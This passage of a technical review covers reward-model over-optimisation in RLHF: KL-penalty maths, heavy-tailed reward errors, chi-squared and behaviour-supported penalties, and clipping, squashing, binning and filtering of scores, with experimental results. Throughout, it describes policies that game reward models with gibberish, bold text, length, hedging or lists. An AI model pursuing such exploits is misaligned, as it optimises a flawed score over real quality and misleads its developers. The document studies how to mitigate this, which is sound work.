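π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and the objective for any policy π becomes

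β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

Each increase of β in the score therefore multiplies a response's probability by e. At β = 0.05, one extra point multiplies it by e^20, or about 485 million. A response that the reference model hardly ever writes can still dominate the policy if its score is high enough.

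Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for 133-token strings that score high on a reward model. Their best string had a log-probability of −1,340 under the reference model, Llama 2 7B-chat, which is equivalent to a chance of about one in 24,000 for each token. For such a string to make up half of the policy's output, its score must exceed the best penalised value the policy could get from all other responses by 1,340β.

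| β | Lead the string needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 134 points |
| 0.05 | 67 points |
| 0.01 | 13.4 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.13 points |

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 did so by 26 points. If it were as improbable as this string, a KL penalty with a β of 0.05 would outweigh that lead, but one with a β of 0.01 would not. The last row uses Wolf and colleagues' coefficient.

The change from safe to unsafe is also abrupt. At β = 0.05, if a string's lead goes from one point below the required amount to one point above it, the string's probability under the policy rises from about two billionths to nearly 1.

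The effect of a given β depends on the reward model's scale. In Christian and colleagues' test of one-word answers, one standard deviation of the scores was 3.46 points on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and under 0.04 on ArmoRM. At β = 0.05, a gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for 69 nats of divergence from the reference policy on the Skywork model, but less than one nat on ArmoRM.

The formula describes where training would end up with unlimited time and samples. In a real run, the policy will never sample a string with a log-probability of −1,340 by chance. Training would have to reach that string through intermediate responses that each score well enough to offset their own KL penalty, so isolated strings of nonsense are harder to reach than the table suggests.

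### Odd responses that cost almost nothing

This obstacle disappears when the reference model already writes the odd response. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, asterisks around the word "LOVE" raised its score by 4.5 points. Suppose the reference model puts 5% of its answers in bold. At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.15 points makes bold answers as common as plain ones, so a lead of 4.5 makes them practically universal. To keep them in the minority, β must be above 1.5, but then a real improvement worth one point would only double the odds of the better answer.

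The KL penalty can also be small for rare failures. In the earlier best-of-N example, one response in a thousand was strange, with a quality of −3 and a score of +10, and the other responses averaged a quality of 0. A probability of one in a thousand is a log-probability of only −6.9. The table applies the formula to the same responses.

| β | Strange responses | Average quality | Average quality if none were strange |
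|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 89% | −2.56 | 1.00 |

A β of 3 keeps the strange responses unlikely, but it also prevents most of the improvement. Best-of-ten sampling, which can't make any response more than ten times as likely as it was, reached an average quality of 1.05 on these responses. The exponential in the KL formula has no such cap.

### When extreme scores are not rare enough

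Kwa and colleagues study what happens when scores have no upper limit. They treat the score as the sum of true quality and an error, and the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(ts) · Pr(score > s) → ∞ as s → ∞, for every t > 0.

Extreme values then become rare more slowly than any exponential. Power-law and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

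If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold s and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/s, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on either side of the threshold. These responses raise the average score by about c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

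(c/s) · log((c/s) / Pr(score > s)).

The table shows this penalty for a gain of at least about 10 points when the scores have a power-law tail, with Pr(score > s) = 1/s³, and when they have an exponential tail, with Pr(score > s) = e^(−s).

| Threshold s | Responses above it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
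| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the power-law tail, the policy does better by writing more extreme responses less often, and the KL penalty approaches zero as it does so. With the exponential tail, which is borderline but still counts as light, the penalty stays near 10 nats. With a normal tail, it would rise with the threshold. In the formula for the best policy, a heavy tail makes the normalising constant Z infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

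Such a policy gains nothing in quality, because almost all its responses are the same as before. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average quality approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. So "catastrophic" in the paper's title means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that the policy becomes harmful. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together.

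The result for light-tailed errors is much more encouraging. If error and quality are independent and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formula shows why for normal distributions. Since exp((quality + error) / β) is the product of exp(quality / β) and exp(error / β), the two factors can be treated separately, and the policy's quality is the same as it would be with a perfect reward model, although some of the KL divergence is wasted on error.

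Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. In their example, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose quality is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses. The paper gives their average quality in the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better middling responses are still more likely to pass a high threshold. With either value, quality stops improving even though the tails are light.

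They suspect this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. The text a reward model overrates most may also be unusually bad, as gibberish is.

A simulation with independent errors selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. When the errors were normal, quality kept rising as the number of samples grew. With log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, quality usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined.

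### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

To find out, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with two reward models, Starling-RM-7B-alpha and a small model from OpenAssistant. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses by Llama 2 7B-chat, each beginning with five random tokens.

OpenAssistant's scores for random strings were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for Llama's responses were too, but they were skewed to the left, so extreme scores tended to be low. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, because they were skewed slightly to the right and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The results for Llama's responses are more relevant, since the theorem concerns text that the reference model writes.

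Samples of this size can't show how the tail behaves for one-in-a-billion responses, so they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24. They then considered a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340), or 13.35 nats.

The paper gives the gain in average score as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the product is 0.019. The printed result would be correct if Llama's average score were −0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. The conclusion holds with either number. A policy could instead use the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats to write only ordinary responses from the top one in 600,000, which would raise the average score far more.

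They also trained a policy with an artificial heavy-tailed error, which added reward according to how often the word "the" appeared. The policy had a billion parameters, and the program adjusted the KL penalty automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they contained little else, and the reward passed a billion. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often natural errors have such tails. Limiting the score would have prevented this outcome, as they point out.

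### Does the gibberish change the picture?

The gibberish from Zhang and colleagues in 2026 outscored good answers by 26 points, while the string that the earlier search found in 2024 scored only about two points above Llama's average. The scores come from different reward models, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a search with few steps can badly underestimate how high nonsense can score.

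Whether the reward distribution has a heavy tail depends on how probable the high-scoring responses are under the reference model, not just on their scores. The gibberish responses ran to 2,048 tokens. If each token had a log-probability of −10, as in the earlier string, a whole response would have a log-probability of about −20,000. To offset the KL penalty, it would need a reward lead of about 1,000 points at β = 0.05, and about 200 even at β = 0.01.

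But the gibberish repeats the same fragments, and language models usually assign high probability to repeated text. If the average log-probability were −1 per token, the required lead would be about 100 points at β = 0.05 and 20 points at β = 0.01, so a lead of 26 would be enough only at β = 0.01. There may also be a great many such strings, and their probabilities add up.

The gibberish makes the evidence for light tails less reassuring, though it doesn't refute it, because a bounded score can still be high enough to outweigh the KL penalty. The experiment can't test the penalty, because training ran without one. It would be useful to measure the log-probability of high-scoring gibberish under an ordinary reference model, which takes one pass through the model.

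### Penalties that grow faster

A chi-squared penalty limits how much more likely any one response can become. It charges the policy for the ratio of the two probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm:

D = ½ · E_ref[(π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1)²].

E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. If β · D replaces the KL penalty, the best policy has

π(y) / π_ref(y) = 1 + (r(y) − c) / β,

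or zero where this would be negative. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now rises in a straight line with its score. In the example with one strange response in a thousand, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.2 gives an average quality of 1.02, with 4.5% strange responses. That is about four times the quality of the best KL row in the table.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If all scores lie within a range of R points and β is the penalty weight, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With both penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million times with the KL penalty alone and about 21 times with both.

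Four possible answers illustrate the difference. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth answer is common and worthless. Since the data may not contain either rare answer, the reward model can easily mix them up and give the worthless one a score of 1.

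With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy then gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. With both penalties, it does so 0.5% of the time and gives the safe answer in nearly all other cases. With a better-chosen β of 0.15, the policy gives the safe answer 94% of the time under the KL penalty alone.

The chi-squared divergence also has a direct link to the reward model's accuracy. The average error on the policy's responses equals the average of error × π/π_ref on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

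√(1 + 2D) · √(mean squared error on the reference model's responses).

A reward model that is accurate on the reference model's responses therefore stays fairly accurate for any policy with a small D. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this, because the reward model's errors can be enormous on a few rare responses that the policy has made more common.

From this, Huang and colleagues prove that their method finds a policy nearly as good as any other policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the comparisons come from the reference model, which isn't true of most off-the-shelf reward models. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is now the range of true rewards. This factor is 485 million for a range of 10 points, so the theorem supports the general approach but doesn't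 give a useful estimate of how much data a developer would need.

The experiment changes the DPO loss and trains a billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judges the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows the win rates.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
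| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting (top row), the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared penalty helps when β is too low or training goes on too long, so it mainly reduces the harm from tuning mistakes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between score and true quality over the reference model's responses. Measuring both in standard deviations, they prove that

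gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ,

where χ² is 2D in the notation above. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and χ² is 1. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, quality must rise by at least a third of one. If the score rises by only 0.7, the bound is negative, and quality may have fallen.

The right-hand side is zero for the reference model, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than that model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. The theorem also requires ρ, which a developer can estimate only by measuring true quality on a sample of responses.

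Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in RLHF with a larger reward model as the gold reward. They trained five policies per setting and reported the median result for the best coefficient.

| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| None (reference model) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice between the two. They differed by 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The KL penalty may also look better here than it would in practice, because the researchers used the gold reward to choose its coefficient. They avoided training a policy directly on the gold reward model because enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

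### Staying close to the reward model's data

All these penalties measure how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but the reward model is reliable near its own training data, which may cover different responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead penalise the policy for responses outside the range that data covers.

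Their reward model keeps the original layer that predicts the next token alongside the new layer that outputs a score. It learns both to rank the responses in the comparisons and to predict their text. As the policy writes, the reward model estimates how likely each token would be in the training responses. A token with a probability below 0.0001 counts as unsupported.

The method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the targets for PPO's critic. After an unsupported token, the critic learns to predict −15, which is below any score the reward model gives. The token then gets a negative advantage, so the policy learns to avoid it. Targets after supported tokens stay the same. In theory, this leads to the best policy that uses only supported tokens, and the policy can drift far from the reference model during training.

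Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores. They collected the responses from three ordinary PPO runs, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and counted how often the reward model and the gold reward model gave the higher score to the same response.

| Run | All tokens supported | Some tokens unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
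| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The drop is large and appears in every run. The stage of training may explain part of it, since unsupported responses become more common late in a run, when the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model. The scores for unsupported responses were still better than guessing, so a strict ban on unsupported tokens loses some useful information. A good answer could also contain a rare name or technical term that falls below the threshold.

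The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against three reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to provide the gold reward. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising for all three reward models, while most of the other methods over-optimised. KL penalties of various strengths failed at distances from the initial policy that were still safe with BSPO. BSPO's threshold needs to be chosen with some care, because training improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001 than at values in between.

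The team also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 training steps, the BSPO policy beat the initial model in 61.5% of comparisons, up from 57.5% at step 79. Plain PPO's win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8% over the same period. This is better evidence than the gold reward because the judge was not another reward model trained on similar data. However, the test didn't include a KL-penalised policy.

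Checking support token by token can miss some kinds of nonsense. Once a response has repeated a phrase several times, another repetition may be the most likely continuation, so a policy stuck in a loop could stay above the threshold. Bold text and padding are common in preference data, so BSPO leaves the reward model's scores for them unchanged even if they are too high.

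## What do clipping, normalising and squashing achieve?

Developers often transform a reward model's scores before using them to train a policy. Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit, normalising rescales the scores to a standard mean and spread, and squashing passes them through a curve that flattens out. These transformations take little compute and don't require retraining the reward model. They can stop a few huge scores from dominating training. But if the reward model scores nonsense above a good answer, almost none of them can move the nonsense below it, because they keep responses in the same order.

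### The same four scores under each transformation

Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The table tracks a bad answer, an average one, a good one and a nonsensical one that scores +40.

| Transformation | Formula | Bad | Average | Good | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | −3 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Fixed offset | r − 1 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 39 |
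| Normalising with the ordinary responses' statistics | (r − 1) / 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 19.5 |
| Normalising with these four scores' statistics | (r − 10.75) / 17.1 | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.34 | 1.71 |
| Min-max scaling | (r + 3) / 43 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Clipping at ±1 | min(max(r, −1), 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalising, then clipping at ±3 | (r − 1) / 2, cut off at ±3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − 1) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
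| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 3) | −6.00 | −2.13 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Binning | rank of the score's bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Filtering | (r − 1) / 2, or 0 if beyond ±3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Shifting every reward by the same amount does not change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective or the advantages in GRPO and RLOO. The main benefit is that PPO's critic does not have to learn a large constant.

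Normalising with fixed statistics doesn't do much more. Dividing every score by 2 has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, and the nonsense still scores far above the other responses. Open-source PPO programs usually normalise this way, taking the mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset such as the reward model's training comparisons, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

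The mean and standard deviation used to normalise scores have to suit the text being scored. Yin and colleagues scored responses segment by segment and found that opening phrases such as greetings tend to get low scores. When they normalised every segment with the same mean and standard deviation, training discouraged greetings and produced what they call an "impolite LM". They fixed this by letting both statistics vary with a segment's position in the response.

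Other programs compute the statistics from the current batch or a running record, so an outlier can distort them. If one response in a batch of 128 scores +40 and the rest are ordinary, the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 4. The good answer's normalised score then falls from 2 to 0.93, while the nonsense response still gets 9.7. Min-max scaling is even more sensitive to outliers because it uses the lowest and highest scores so far. One score of +40 squeezes the three real answers into the bottom fifth of the range, and later answers stay squeezed because the recorded maximum never falls.

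Clipping raw scores at ±1 gives the average answer, the good answer and the nonsense the same score. The limit is too tight here, but the more basic problem is that raw scores have no natural zero. If a reward model scored all ordinary answers below −1, this rule would raise them all to −1 and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

The sigmoid is bounded on both sides, but the log-sigmoid is bounded only above. Below its reference point (3 in the table), it is almost a straight line. A score of −30 becomes −33, so the log-sigmoid doesn't protect a training update from low outliers.

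### Does nonsense lose its lead?

If a transformation never reverses the order of two scores, the highest-scoring response stays at the top or ties for it. Best-of-N sampling therefore picks the same response after a strictly increasing transformation such as the sigmoid, however much that response's lead shrinks, unless rounding creates a tie.

Clipping can help best-of-N a little, because it creates ties. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand was strange and scored +10, best-of-1,000 selected a strange response 63% of the time, and average quality was −1.05. If we clip scores at 3 and pick at random among the tied responses, about 17 ordinary responses tie with each strange one, so the chance of selecting a strange response falls to 6% and average quality rises to 1.49.

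The effect of clipping depends heavily on the limit. Clipping at 5 lowers the chance only from 63% to 58%, because few ordinary responses score that high, and clipping at 10 does nothing. It is hard for a developer to choose a limit that helps without knowing how high good answers can score.

Filtering is the only transformation in the table that moves the nonsense below the good answer, because it treats very high scores as errors. It would also move a brilliant answer down if that answer scored very high, and nonsense with a normalised score of 2.9 would still rank at the top.

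### What does a bound achieve?

A bound stops rare huge scores from making up for many bad answers. A policy that writes the bad answer 90% of the time and the nonsense 10% of the time has a mean raw score of 1.3, while a policy that always writes the average answer scores 1. With the sigmoid, the first policy's mean score is 0.12 and the second's is 0.50. Normalising without clipping doesn't change which policy scores higher.

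Bounding no longer protects against nonsense if the policy can write it every time. The policy's average reward under the sigmoid is then 1.00, slightly above the 0.98 for a policy that always writes the good answer. Bounding removes the incentive to gamble on nonsense, including the unlimited reward that heavy-tailed scores make possible, but leaves a small incentive to write nonsense consistently.

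If scores stay between 0 and 1, a KL penalty can outweigh the small incentive they create. With β at 0.05, optimisation can still raise a response's log-probability by 20 nats, making it about 485 million times as likely. Kwa and colleagues found a random-looking string with a log-probability of −1,340, which would remain extremely unlikely even after that increase.

Common quirks are harder to suppress. In the earlier example, bold text adds 4.5 points and starts out in 5% of answers. If the plain answer scores the same as the sigmoid's reference point, bold text raises the transformed score from 0.50 to 0.99, and at β = 0.05 almost every answer ends up with bold text. If the plain answer is already four points above the reference point, bold text adds only 0.018, and its share rises from 5% to 7%. The sigmoid therefore limits the effect of bold text mostly when answers already score well.

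Bounding also changes single updates. In the earlier GRPO group, with seven ordinary scores between 0.8 and 1.6 and an eighth of +40, the worst and best ordinary answers have almost equal advantages without a transformation, at −0.41 and −0.35. Applying a sigmoid centred on 1.2 first changes these to −0.91 and +0.20, so the update again treats the two answers differently and reinforces the better one. The nonsensical response still gets +2.47, barely less than the +2.65 from the raw scores, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the squashing.

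### Experiments with clipping

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports detailed early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on Chinese prompts. Under plain PPO the scores kept rising, but evaluations by human judges and GPT-4 showed that higher scores didn't mean better behaviour. The policy had collapsed into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Its responses grew longer, and its next-token probabilities became more concentrated. The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail only after the collapse, so a long tail may appear too late to serve as a warning.

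They tried several remedies. Dividing scores by a running standard deviation made no difference. Normalising and then clipping them made training steadier:

r̃ = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ).

With δ = 0.3, about three-quarters of normally distributed scores lie beyond the limits, so most responses get one of two values. Even with this strict limit, the policy's distance from the reference model and the length of its responses kept rising, which the team took as a sign that longer training would end in the same collapse. Looser limits let the policy reach higher scores late in training, but again the higher scores didn't indicate better answers.

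Clipping the advantages instead of the scores had a similar effect but was harder to tune. Combining limits on the scores, the advantages and the critic could make training worse, so the paper advises against it. Of the methods tested, only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for entropy (the variety of the policy's output) kept training stable for long. The entropy bonus failed after a 10% change to one of its thresholds, so the KL penalty was the practical choice.

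The final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips the scores, adds a KL penalty and trains the critic before the policy. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The paper doesn't report how much clipping contributed, and the models are now old. But the basic result fits the arithmetic above, since clipping limits the reward a nonsensical response can get and the KL penalty reduces the net reward for drifting towards such responses.

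In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested clipping as a remedy for overlong answers. They limited raw scores to the range from −c to c and compared policies at similar response lengths, because judges also tend to favour long answers. Some limits improved PPO's results at lengths close to the starting model's. A suitable limit also helped ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic, but c = 1 held back learning because better answers no longer earned more reward. They conclude that clipping needs careful tuning.

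The best limit also depends on how serious the reward model's flaws are. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training comparisons favoured answers that followed instructions correctly, but some favoured hedging words such as "possibly" in equally correct answers. Clipping worked well when hedging comparisons made up 10% of the data, but was "disastrous" for the main task when they made up 20%.

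Clipping may sacrifice correctness instead of containing the exploit. If a correct, confident answer already scores near the limit, clipping could remove part of its reward for correctness, while an incorrect answer could still gain points by hedging. This is because a limit on the total score applies to deserved and undeserved points alike.

### Experiments with squashing

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy that writes each response with a probability proportional to

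π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y) / β), where u is the transformed score. The two expressions match if

u = log P(good | y) = log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With β = 1, optimising raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten. Optimising the log-sigmoid of the scores raises that ratio by about 1%. The smaller change seems more sensible, since few people would notice the difference in quality and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

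The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct, so it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. A nonsensical response that scores +40 is still treated as almost certainly good. The log-sigmoid only prevents it from receiving much more reward than other responses treated as almost certainly good.

Wang and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless, using PPO with a range of KL penalties. For helpfulness, they set the reference score, r_ref, to the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they set it to the score of a stock refusal. Policies trained on transformed scores won more comparisons than those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. This held under two different judges, although one was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

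Training on the transformed scores also produced fewer responses with very low or very high raw scores. As the policies trained on raw scores drifted, they learned to format answers as lists or to tell users to consult a professional. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid did both much less often.

The choice of reference score matters as much as the choice of squashing function. Subtracting the reference score without squashing made no difference, as theory predicts. Squashing with the reference fixed at 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores, because 0 can be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

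Squashing is also useful for combining reward models, because it stops an absurdly high score from one model from making up for a low score from another. Suppose one response scores 39 points above the reference on helpfulness and 5 points below it on harmlessness, while another scores one point above on both. The raw scores add up to 34 for the first response and 2 for the second, but their log-sigmoids add up to −5.0 and −0.6, so the second response ranks higher.

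Fu and colleagues prefer the plain sigmoid. From the new response's score, they subtract the score of a reference model's response to the same prompt, then apply σ and average the result over several reference responses. The transformed score is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to the reference model's. To compare this with other transformations, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over the data and used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates are against the starting model and control for length. MT-Bench is a chat benchmark marked out of 10.

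| Scores used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Normalised with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed as badly as no transformation, and the policy's answers became more than three times as long as the starting model's. This may be because the upper limit moved with the running mean of the scores, which rose as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. In another test by Fu and colleagues, fixed ceilings on the score did reduce over-optimisation, and lower ceilings worked better.

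Min-max scaling did well even though outliers distort it badly. The distortion may have helped by slowing optimisation. Each new record score shrinks the differences between all the other scaled scores, so the KL penalty carries more weight relative to the reward as scores climb.

The sigmoid shrinks reward differences, so the same KL penalty is relatively stronger with it than with raw scores, which complicates the comparison. At its steepest, the sigmoid turns one raw point into a quarter of a point, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.02 or more would on raw scores. A stronger penalty on raw scores also improved win rates in their tests, so a better-tuned raw baseline would probably have lost by less. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty and compared policies at equal distances from the starting model, so their results are less open to this objection.

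Different tuning may also explain why the log-sigmoid did well for Wang and colleagues but was only average in this experiment, where the KL penalty was weak. The log-sigmoid barely shrinks the differences between low scores, so it doesn't strengthen the penalty relative to the reward in that range.

Bounding the reward doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred three points above the reference, which also stays between 0 and 1. The policy learned slowly at first because most of its answers fell on the flat part of the curve, and it later over-optimised.

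In further tests with four base models, PPO on raw scores broke down completely on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while training with the sigmoid remained stable. On Qwen3-4B neither version broke down, and the sigmoid helped little. Even where the sigmoid helped, it did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main effect was to keep the policy good for longer, which gives developers more time to notice that the score has levelled off and stop training.

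### Rounding scores into bins

All these transformations except tight clipping preserve small score differences between good answers, and many of those differences mean nothing. Viswanathan and colleagues used two reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events.

| Answer | Correct | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
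|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Djokovic scores 18 points above Farah on Skywork V1, although both answers are correct. Farah also scores below Sock, who didn't win. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer certain champions for no good reason. No transformation that preserves order can correct the ranking of Sock above Farah.

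Viswanathan and colleagues propose giving similar scores the same value. They run the reward model several times on each response, with 2% of its internal signals randomly switched off, to measure how much the score varies. They then group responses so that the scores of any two in a group probably differ by less than a set amount, Δ, and replace each score with the rank of its group.

On a set of questions with several correct answers, this raised the share of equally good pairs that got nearly equal scores from 42% to 53% for Skywork V1. The share of unequal pairs ranked correctly fell only from 99% to 97%. For another reward model, GRM, the first share rose from 41% to 79%, but the second fell from 97% to 83%, a large loss of accuracy.

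Binning also reduced excessive hedging in the experiment with the flawed reward models, but the results with real reward models were less consistent. The next table shows the percentage of maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved after GRPO training, averaged over three runs. Before training, it solved 47.2%.

| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Binned, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Binned, β = 0.05 |
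|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Binning helped most where training on raw scores did serious damage, but even there the binned policies performed worse than the starting model. The paper reports no significant losses from binning, but the average for Skywork V2 fell by 18 points at β = 0.05. This drop wasn't significant because one of the three runs had failed, which made the spread very wide. The extra passes through the reward model also slowed training by about 13%.

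Binning offers little protection against nonsense. The theory behind it assumes that the reward model's error is always less than half the gap between two levels of quality, and a score of +40 for nonsense violates that assumption. Wide bins can even make things worse. Viswanathan and colleagues used a bin width of Δ = 10 for the Skywork models. That would be too wide for the four scores in the first table, because the bad, average and good answers would share one bin and the nonsense would be alone in the top bin. In a GRPO group with seven such answers and one piece of nonsense, training would reinforce only the nonsense.

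### Discarding extreme advantages

A filter removes an outlier's influence instead of limiting it. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) standardise the advantages over the batch and set any beyond ±3 to zero. They were training a model to judge which of two answers is better, with rewards from fixed rules instead of a learned score. Late in training, almost every judgement was correct, so a rare wrong one could get an extreme advantage. In a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single reward of 0, the response with the 0 gets an advantage of −15.96, which they found could destabilise training. Removing the filter made training less stable and the final model less accurate.

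A filter like this would also discard a single score of +40 in a large batch. But the outlier would still have inflated the standard deviation, so the other advantages would be too small unless the program recomputed them without that score.

The filter also stops working once nonsense becomes common. If a batch contains only two levels of reward, the rarer one has an advantage beyond ±3 only while it makes up less than 10% of the batch. In GRPO groups of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, so the filter would never discard anything. In the judging task, the filter discards the only mistake in the batch, which may be the response most worth learning from.

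### Penalties for unfinished responses

Some bad responses are easy to recognise without a reward model. If a response reaches the length limit before the policy writes its end-of-text token, it is unfinished, or the policy is stuck in a loop. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the open-source library TRL, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every such response. The example command sets this penalty to 1.0.

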